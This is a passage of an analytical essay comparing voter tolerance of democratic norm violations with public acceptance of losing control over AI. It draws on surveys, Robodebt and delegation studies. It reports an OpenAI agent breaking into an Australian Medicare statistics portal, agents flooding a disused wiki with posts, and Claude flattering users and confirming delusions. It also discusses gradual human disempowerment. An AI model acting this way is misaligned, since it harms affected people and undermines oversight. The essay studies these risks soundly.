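The two sides of the dispute are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Graham and Svolik's respondents rated undemocratic practices on their own, while Krishnarajan's judged them alongside a policy they favored. The same person could know that barring journalists is undemocratic when asked about it alone, and later make an exception for a senator who wants lower taxes. Whether this person has knowingly traded democracy away depends partly on how hard they thought about it when making the exception.

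Other voters who tolerate norm-breaking are not mistaken by their own standards. Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen ran a candidate-choice experiment in Poland for *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*. They found that people who strongly valued courts, minority rights and limits on government punished norm-breaking candidates, including those of their own party, more than people with weaker commitments did. Someone who thinks democracy means that the majority gets its way may see little wrong with a government that ignores a court. Similarly, a person who thinks human control over AI means getting what they ask for will see no loss of control in a system that always provides it, even if nobody could reverse its decisions.

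Voters also often overlook, misread and excuse violations of democratic norms, so the contrast with AI is one of degree. But they misread violations largely because they want their side to win. Krishnarajan found that opinions split further over the most blatant violations, such as banning opponents from running for office, so making a violation clearer may not help much. If people have no side to defend when they judge an AI system, they should find it easier to recognise a loss of control once someone points it out.

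### What Britons thought once they knew the risks

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when someone points out a loss of control. They recruited a sample that resembled the British population in age, sex and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198 people. Each person read three descriptions of how their country might run a public service, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. A computer picked each description at random from five versions.

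In the human version about taxes, officials checked each return by hand, which was slow and led to some mistakes. In the benefits version, an AI system checked returns in seconds, so people got their refunds sooner and the state saved money. The other three versions repeated these benefits word for word and then added a problem:

- **Dependency:** The tax office had laid off so many auditors that nobody could find the cause when the system made errors on the returns of self-employed people, and going back to human checks was hardly possible.
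- **Contestability:** Officials still signed every assessment but had no time to read them, and the AI system was also the first to review objections. Only people who went to court had a right to have a human look at their case.
- **Assessability:** The manufacturer refused to reveal how the system worked, and the system gave no reasons for its decisions.

After each description, respondents rated how much they agreed with two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control, one of which was that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect their lives. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about as much as now.

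| Version | Sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 5.43 |

Describing only the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also slightly raised the sense of lost control, by 0.36 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.48). Adding any of the three problems lowered trust below its level in the version with human officials. The share of people who scored above the midpoint of the scale for lost control rose from 45.4 percent with human officials to 81.6 percent when the added problem was dependency. Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of people wanted less AI, depending on the problem.

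Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government introduces AI, the service improves and trust rises, so the government introduces more. The problems become apparent only once the government depends on the system. The experiment can't show this happening over time, but it shows how much people's reactions could depend on what they know. Someone who gets a quick refund from an office that can no longer check its own AI system has roughly the same information as readers of the benefits version. That version increased readers' sense of lost control a little over a quarter as much as the dependency version did. So people who weren't told about the dependency would probably still feel some unease, but much less than if they knew.

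Some of the strong reaction comes from how the researchers wrote the descriptions. The dependency version describes an office "at the mercy of the AI system" after a failure nobody could explain, and the contestability version includes the phrase "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". A government would choose gentler words, and people might react less strongly to them. The human officials in the descriptions were slow and sometimes careless, but none refused to give reasons or approved a colleague's work without checking it, as real officials sometimes do.

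More importantly, a description like this can't show what people would do. It gives respondents the facts, as the candidate-choice experiments do, so we can't tell whether they would find out by themselves. Respondents also gave up nothing by demanding less AI, as in the polls on human control. Nobody knows how many of the roughly two thirds who wanted less AI would vote for a party that promised it, or would still remember the problem a month later. Wuttke and colleagues caution that reactions to real systems could differ.

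### Growing richer with less say

The people in these descriptions could complain about a specific tax office, but people who lost influence across the whole economy might notice only that they were better off. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people keep their wealth, and may even get richer through shares, government payments or a universal basic income, while AI systems make more of the economic decisions and control more of the resources.

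For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labor. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people receive 60. AI then quadruples output to 400, and people's share falls to 30 percent, which is 120. Their income has doubled even though their share of output has halved. A family that compares its income with last year's sees steady improvement. The government sees rapid growth and may well win the next election on it. In the extreme case Kulveit and colleagues describe, almost all economic activity could eventually serve purposes unrelated to people.

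The change would show up sooner in the price of things that nobody can make more of, such as land. If total output quadruples and land prices rise as fast, a plot that cost 10 will cost 40, and people whose income has doubled will be able to afford half as much land. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for energy and raw materials too. High rents and electricity bills might therefore be the first sign that most families notice, but they could easily blame more familiar causes, such as greedy landlords or high interest rates.

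A falling share of income is also not the same as a loss of control, because a country could tax AI companies heavily and still keep humans in charge of every important decision. Measuring only money could therefore raise a false alarm, or miss a loss of control in a country that shares its wealth generously.

Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone and to protect human influence, though they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. A reasonable start would be to track two numbers in their account, labor's share of output and household spending, which is now around 70 percent of the American economy. If labor's share fell, and household spending fell well below its present level, companies would depend less on people as workers and as customers. Neither number measures who makes the decisions, so a government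 could also count how often a human overturns an AI system's refusal, or ask how long each of its offices could keep working without AI.

Such numbers matter most for losses that people get used to, as the study of democracy shows. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks experts to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The group's paper *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports that the rating stayed between 60 and 70 throughout Donald Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency, then fell to 53 in April 2025. It was back at 60 in the survey that ended in January 2026. Experts can get used to changes too, but readers who have forgotten what was normal in 2019 can look up the ratings from that year. A similar record for human control over AI would have to begin soon, because researchers can't survey the offices of 2026 after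 the fact.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an automated system can harm people before a government stops it. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The scheme used no AI. It divided a person's yearly pay, as recorded by the tax office, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the pay the person had reported each fortnight.

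Averaging income over a year gives badly wrong results for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when they claim benefits. The average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight on benefits. The government then expected people in this position to prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

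Internal legal advice had cast doubt on the method in 2014, before the scheme began, but the public didn't know about that advice. The harm was public by early 2017, when newspapers were reporting false debts and people were sharing their letters online. Yet the government didn't give up the method until November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it promised to refund more than 700 million dollars. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

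The scheme's illegality was the main thing that stayed hidden for years. Hundreds of thousands of people received debt notices, but each could see only their own, and many must have wondered whether they had made a mistake. Everyone else could read about the scheme and take it for an ordinary crackdown on overpayments, as the government described it. The correction came through the courts. Voters had re-elected the government in May 2019, more than two years after the first reports, though few can have been voting on the scheme.

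A loss of control over AI could take longer to expose. A person who received a Robodebt letter could check the amount against their payslips, but someone whose application an AI system ranks slightly too low has nothing to check the ranking against. However, an AI system can leave a record of every decision, and an inquiry could search those records for patterns that no single applicant would see. That helps only if the law requires the agency to keep the records and lets somebody outside the agency read them.

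### From June to September

Even a dated incident with complete records can take months to reach the people who should know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In the early hours of June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal while researching medical spending. The portal was run by Services Australia, the successor of the department behind Robodebt. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, and the prime minister's office heard on September 19.

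| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | up to 54 days | Possibly nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI |
| September 10 to September 19 | 9 days | OpenAI and, from September 11, Services Australia |

Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, reports Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The complaint is fair for the 29 days in which OpenAI knew and did not tell the agency, but more than half of the delay came before that, when OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. The email OpenAI eventually sent sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, notes that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients'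 records.

OpenAI was also slow to disclose another incident that became public that September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German website for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts were public, but hardly anyone had a reason to visit the site. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective pieced the story together from the site's edit history, though OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such behavior and said the industry had no clear standard for doing so, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

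A reporting rule would help with incidents like these. A law giving companies three days from discovery, for example, would have cut the Medicare delay by almost four weeks. It would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, and it would help even less with a gradual loss of control, because nobody can name the day a tax office's remaining staff stopped being able to check its AI system's work.

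### People who don't know can't tolerate

People can tolerate a loss only if they know about it, because tolerating something involves disapproving of it. A family that doesn't realise it is losing influence therefore isn't tolerating the loss, unlike a partisan who dislikes a candidate's attack on the press but votes for the candidate anyway. The candidate-choice experiments are evidence about the partisan but provide very little about the family, so the comparison with voters is weaker where a loss of control goes unseen.

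A loss of control over AI that nobody sees is more dangerous than norm-breaking that voters can see. Voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment punished violators at least mildly, but nobody can punish the person responsible for a loss that goes unseen. Most of those voters disapproved of the violations they saw, so visibility can't explain their tolerance. When a loss of control is hidden, people have no chance to disapprove of it, and every other reason for going along remains.

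The reactions of Wuttke and colleagues' respondents offer some hope. With AI, more of the problem seems to be a lack of information, so telling people about a loss of control could achieve more than telling partisans about another attack on the courts. But companies and government agencies usually know first, and they have reasons to delay telling the public. People who have relied on a service for years may also not want to hear that it has a hidden drawback, a motive that respondents reading about an imaginary tax office didn't have.

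A tax office could find out how dependent it is on its AI system by switching the system off for one week a year and having its staff do the work. Refunds would arrive late, and some people would complain. If the staff managed, the office would know it could still take the work back, and taxpayers would have seen the delays involved in keeping that ability. If the staff couldn't do it, the office would have learned this in a week it had chosen and prepared for, and it could switch the system back on.

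## Whether convenience moves people as party loyalty does

If a tax office switched off its AI system for one week a year, most taxpayers would notice only that their refunds came late. Some would accept the delay and others would demand the system back, depending on how much they valued an early refund. Few would defend the system as stubbornly as partisans defend their politicians. But even without such loyalty, people could lose control over AI if they never had much reason to resist.

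### How loyalty and convenience work

Party loyalty is a lasting attachment that has become part of how a person sees themselves. It biases their judgement, which is why Krishnarajan's respondents could condemn an opponent for conduct they accepted from an ally. It also makes mistakes hard to admit, because a loyal voter who condemns the party has to ask why they supported it for so long. Loyal voters often share the attachment with family and friends, who may disapprove of a change of mind.

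Convenience is a private gain. A person who lets an AI system plan a holiday saves an evening whether or not anyone else does the same, and has no reason to pretend the plan is better than it is. Convenience influences people largely through habit and inattention. Someone who accepted the suggested hotel last year will probably accept this year's suggestion without comparing prices.

Partisans count their party's victory as a gain, and they also discount its violations, by about half in Graham and Svolik's estimate. Convenience is a gain too, but it doesn't make people discount what they lose. Suppose two people each stand to gain 0.3 by accepting a loss that would normally count as 0.4. The person gaining convenience refuses, while the partisan counts the loss as 0.2 and accepts.

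In practice, both loyalty and convenience influence voters and AI users. Many people vote for a party out of habit or because it promises to cut their taxes, and some AI enthusiasts take criticism of their favorite model personally. If gains unrelated to party can also make voters tolerate norm-breaking, the comparison with AI doesn't depend on party loyalty.

### Competence, income and democracy

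Competence is one such gain. A candidate-choice experiment in five countries varied the candidates' competence and whether they respected democratic rules. Contrary to expectations, voters punished competent candidates for breaking the rules as much as they punished incompetent ones. But voters also favored competence itself, so competent violators still had more support than incompetent ones. The results held up when other researchers reran the analysis.

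Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average candidate gets 50 percent, a violation subtracts 12 points and competence adds 10. A competent violator then gets 48 percent, so competence nearly offsets the violation, though nobody has excused it. Convenience probably works the same way. A fast, reliable AI system gives people more to weigh against a loss of control, but it doesn't make the loss look smaller. The British respondents who read about quicker tax refunds did not feel more in control because of them.

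Voters want a lot of money to give up free elections altogether. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) surveyed 2,000 people in each of three countries for *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*. Each respondent rated seven pairs of invented societies, which differed in whether they had free elections, the respondent's own income, the country's average income, inequality, public health insurance, and whether effort or connections helped people get ahead. Adserà and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how much each feature mattered, then divided the weight of free elections by the weight of income to find the raise that would make up for losing free elections.

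| Country | Weight of free elections | Weight of extra income equal to the national average | Extra income needed to give up free elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.4% | 25.2% | 168% of the national average |
| France | 36.4% | 15.4% | 236% |
| United States | 51.6% | 23.5% | 219% |

No respondent saw an offer that large. The incomes in the survey ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so the prices rest on the assumption that each additional dollar matters as much as the one before. Money usually matters less to people the more they have, so the true prices could be higher. Within the range that Americans saw, moving from the lowest income to the highest mattered only about a fifth as much as free elections. These are averages, though, and a minority in each country gave democracy no positive weight.

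An AI system that saves an hour a week is worth much less to people than a tripled income, but people don't hand over control of society in a single transaction. The American price for giving up free elections is 13,165 dollars a month. If someone could buy free elections in a thousand equal pieces, and people priced each piece in proportion, one piece would cost about 13 dollars a month, roughly the price of a streaming subscription. The price may be even lower, since Ferrer and colleagues found that people give up liberal principles more readily one at a time.

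Economic hardship may also make people more willing to give up democratic principles. Mortenson and Nisbet (2025), in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, asked 623 Americans to pick their ideal democracy from five pairs of invented countries. The countries differed in political equality, the rule of law, freedom of expression and economic well-being. On each, a country could treat everyone well, favor people like the respondent, or disadvantage them. Most respondents preferred equal treatment, but they chose countries with equal treatment less often if people like them would be poor there.

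Northwestern University announced the study in *Pocketbook realities reshape Americans’ commitment to democratic ideals*, claiming that economic conditions had a larger influence than ideology. The paper supports this only tentatively, because the finding about ideology comes from an exploratory analysis. Some of the drop in support is also unsurprising. People avoid a country where they would be poor, whatever its courts are like, and this need not mean they care any less about fair courts. A more telling result is that the influence of each democratic principle on people's choices varied with economic conditions. But Mortenson and Nisbet can't show statistically whether hardship weakens people's principles or the principles change how much hardship matters to them.

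The respondents most committed to civil liberties instead preferred a country where everyone's needs were met to one where people like them were wealthy. This result is also exploratory, but it is consistent with other experiments in which a minority of voters put democracy first.

So voters can accept a loss of democracy in exchange for enough money or competence, even when they have no party to defend. It is harder to conclude that convenience would have the same effect, because being unable to pay the rent is a much better reason to compromise on free speech than wanting to skip some paperwork is to give up control.

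### What people pay to decide for themselves

People value making decisions even when it earns them nothing. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated this value from the money a decision brings in. Participants could keep a decision that affected their earnings or hand it to someone else, and the researchers worked out the terms on which participants found both options equally attractive. Participants then valued the same possible earnings as simple gambles with no decision attached.

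Suppose a participant is indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it over, but later values the earnings from keeping it at 20 dollars and the earnings from handing it over at 23. Making the decision must then have been worth 3 dollars to this person. Most participants valued decision rights in this way.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan on why people value decision rights for their own sake. The experiments tested three possible motives, which were power, independence from others and self-reliance, and found that only self-reliance mattered. People who merely disliked depending on others might happily hand a decision to a machine, but people who want to rely on themselves lose something whether a person or a machine decides.

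A bargaining experiment with AI seems to show people giving up gains to keep control. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help: an adviser that suggested offers, a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate that made the offers by itself. The same AI model, which is better at this game than people are, powered all three.

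Forty-four percent of players preferred the adviser, and only 19 percent preferred the delegate. Yet groups earned significantly more only when they had the delegate, because players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored good suggestions. Opponents who had no help also earned 21.6 percent more when a player used the delegate, because it proposed trades that were good for both sides.

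But Zhu and colleagues did not tell the players how good the AI was, so many may not have known that keeping control was costing them money. If so, they may give up control as they learn how good the AI is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy handed more decisions to it. When they received evidence about its accuracy, they changed their minds in the right direction, but only about half as far as prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. This suggests that people would hand more decisions to a better AI system, but more slowly than the evidence warranted.

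A right to overrule the AI may be enough to reassure people. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants played companies that set prices. One group could hand its pricing to an algorithm at the start of each round, while another received the algorithm's recommendations and could override them. People relied on the algorithm more when they could override it. That is sensible if they check its prices, but the officials in the British experiment had no time to use their right to overrule their AI system. A company or government that wants people to accept automation can easily offer such a right, and it may satisfy people even if they can hardly ever use it.

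People's willingness to hand over control also depends on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about tasks in nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to automate travel and communication than health care or professional work. They wanted more automation of a task if they expected it to save money or had already used AI for it, and less if they feared it would make the task less fulfilling. Many wanted AI to do most of the work while they kept some oversight or the final say.

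The link with earlier use could mean that delegating becomes a habit, or that people who like delegating start sooner. Either way, this selectiveness is unlike party loyalty. A loyal Republican will usually vote Republican for governor, senator and president, but may let an AI system book a flight and refuse to let it change a prescription.

### Giving up privacy for a pizza

People can care about something and still give it away for very little. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) studied thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology choosing a digital wallet, a program for holding digital money. The students said they cared about privacy, but gave up private data for convenience or small rewards. Many stopped protecting their friends' privacy when offered a free pizza (World Economic Forum, *Would you give up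 your friend's privacy for pizza?*, 2017). In the same article, Susan Athey said that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

The students may have cared much less about privacy than they said. But the researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which ones students chose, often against their stated preferences. A student weighing privacy against convenience would have had little reason to care which wallet came first. It seems more likely that many students simply picked a wallet near the top of the list.

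Telling the students more about what they were giving up did not help, which is a reason to doubt that people will protect their control over AI once somebody explains the danger. Wuttke and colleagues' respondents reacted strongly to such an explanation, but they only had to give an opinion, while the students had a task to finish. A friend's contact details are a small thing to give away, though, and people might be more careful with a decision about their own medical treatment.

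Habit makes it harder to stop using an AI system than to start. Suppose a system saves someone effort worth 0.3, and this person gives control a weight of 0.8. They will start using it if they expect to lose less than 0.375 units of control, because 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. A year later, going back to the old way would take effort worth 0.2, so they will stop only if the loss exceeds 0.625, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.3 + 0.2. If the loss is 0.5, they will keep using a system they would refuse if it were new to them. If they also forget how to do the task, and the effort of going back rises to 0.6, they will stay until the loss exceeds 1.125.

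The system never saves this person more than 0.3, but leaving it has become more trouble, so somebody who looked only at their behavior would think that they valued it more each year. A partisan may find leaving just as hard but usually believes that the party deserves support, while the user in the example can stay without believing anything good about the system.

### Users who want a platform gone

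Some people use a product every day even though they would prefer that it did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in which the students' answers had real consequences. On the standard measure, which holds everyone else's use of the platform constant, students benefited from having an account. When the researchers also counted the platforms' harm to non-users, they found a net loss.

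Bursztyn and colleagues explain that the harm comes largely from being left out, since people who don't use a popular platform may miss what their friends are doing. Suppose a student rates a world without TikTok at 0, using it with everyone else at −3, and being the only one without it at −10. Someone would have to pay this student 7 to quit alone. A researcher could conclude that TikTok is worth 7 to the student, but the student would pay up to 3 to see it disappear.

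AI could trap people in the same way. If most job applicants use AI to send a hundred polished letters each, an applicant who writes five by hand may never get an interview, even if everyone was happier when nobody sent more than ten. Using AI is therefore weak evidence that these applicants like the result, and the same is true of the insurers who drop human review because their competitors do.

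Such users resemble voters who stay with a party because they would lose too much by leaving. But they have no loyalty to the thing they use, and this matters when someone offers everybody a way out. A partisan who disapproves of a politician's conduct still wants the party to win, and few would vote to abolish it, whereas many of the students wanted to abolish an app they opened every day. A proposal to limit AI might therefore find supporters among the people who use it most. The evidence comes from college students and social media, though, and may not carry over to AI, because an AI system that checks a spreadsheet is useful even to someone whose friends don't use it.

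### Conversations that users liked

People may also enjoy handing over their judgement, which would make them harder to win back than users who feel trapped. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The team had Claude rate whether a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed people's delusions of persecution or wrote every message they sent to a romantic partner.

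Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

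Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Companies use people's preferences to train AI systems, so a company that simply rewarded whatever users liked could produce a model that encouraged them to give up their own judgement. When the researchers tested one of Anthropic's own training tools, which predicts which answers people will prefer, it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

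A risky conversation does not always lead to harm, since someone may ask Claude to write a difficult message, agree with every word and send it without regret. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

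The ratings are also limited because most people don't rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Users rated whole conversations, so someone might have liked a useful recipe at the beginning and not noticed bad advice at the end. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that told them to think for themselves.

The study also covers only part of what human control over AI means. It examines whether individuals judge and act in line with their own values, but not whether a hospital could still work without its AI system. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment in the study unless people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so a driver who can no longer find the way without satellite navigation would not count.

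The ratings suggest an important difference between convenience and a wish to be right. Users who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written, gave a thumbs up much less often than average. That is partly because the researchers often recognised these cases by the users' regret. But the users did express regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". They had saved some effort, and they could admit the mistake once it went badly.

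Users who had adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs up more often than average, and most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. In conversations with a risk of false beliefs, Claude had most often agreed too readily with what people already thought. These users were assured that they were right and that others were to blame, which is closer to what a party gives its supporters than convenience is. AI may therefore distort people's judgement when it flatters them, even if its convenience does not.

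### If a school says no

A public body can also refuse a convenience on behalf of the people who would enjoy it. A school district, for example, could ban its students from using AI for schoolwork.

Convenience is easier to refuse in a school than almost anywhere else. A tax return is useful no matter who fills it in, but teachers assign essays so that students will learn by writing them, and an essay that takes no effort is largely useless. Adults can see what students stand to lose, and the students who would have to do more work don't make the decision. A school ban on AI would therefore be weak evidence about whether people would give up a convenience of their own.

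But a rule for everyone can remove the pressure to go along. A student who refuses to use AI may get worse marks than classmates who use it. If the district bans AI in school, that student won't fall behind during school hours, though classmates could still use it at home. A hospital board or tax authority could make a similar decision, but it would have to justify longer waits to patients or taxpayers, who can vote or complain to their representatives.

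### A weaker motive that meets less resistance

Convenience is the weaker of the two motives. Its strength changes with the task and sometimes with the order in which options are listed, and people who have acted on it can admit they were wrong. But it also has less to overcome. Voters who support a norm-breaker usually know about the violation, and hear about it again from the other party. A person who accepts an AI system's suggestion may be aware only of the time saved.

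A weak motive can lead to the same result as a strong one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a partisan gains 0.6 by staying with a norm-breaking politician and a user gains 0.1 from an AI system. Each would count the loss as 0.8 if they judged it fully and fairly. The partisan discounts it by half, to 0.4, and stays. The user notices only a tenth of it, 0.08, and keeps using the system.

If somebody then shows both of them the whole loss, the partisan still counts it as 0.4 and stays, but the user compares a gain of 0.1 with a loss of 0.8 and leaves. This assumes that leaving takes no effort. If the user depends on the system and going back would take effort worth 0.9, staying is worth 1.0 in total, and the user stays.

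Convenience therefore differs from party loyalty, except where AI flatters people or becomes part of how they see themselves. Loyalty also caused only some of the voters' tolerance, since voters excuse norm-breaking for the sake of policy, competence and money too. People who feel no loyalty to an AI system should find it easier to correct a loss of control, if they notice it and can still do without the system.

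That makes small changes worth trying early. In Athey and colleagues' study, students chose different wallets when a different one came first in the list. If an insurer's website offered human review at the top of the page instead of the bottom, more customers would probably choose it. Reordering the names on a ballot would not make loyal voters desert a norm-breaking candidate.
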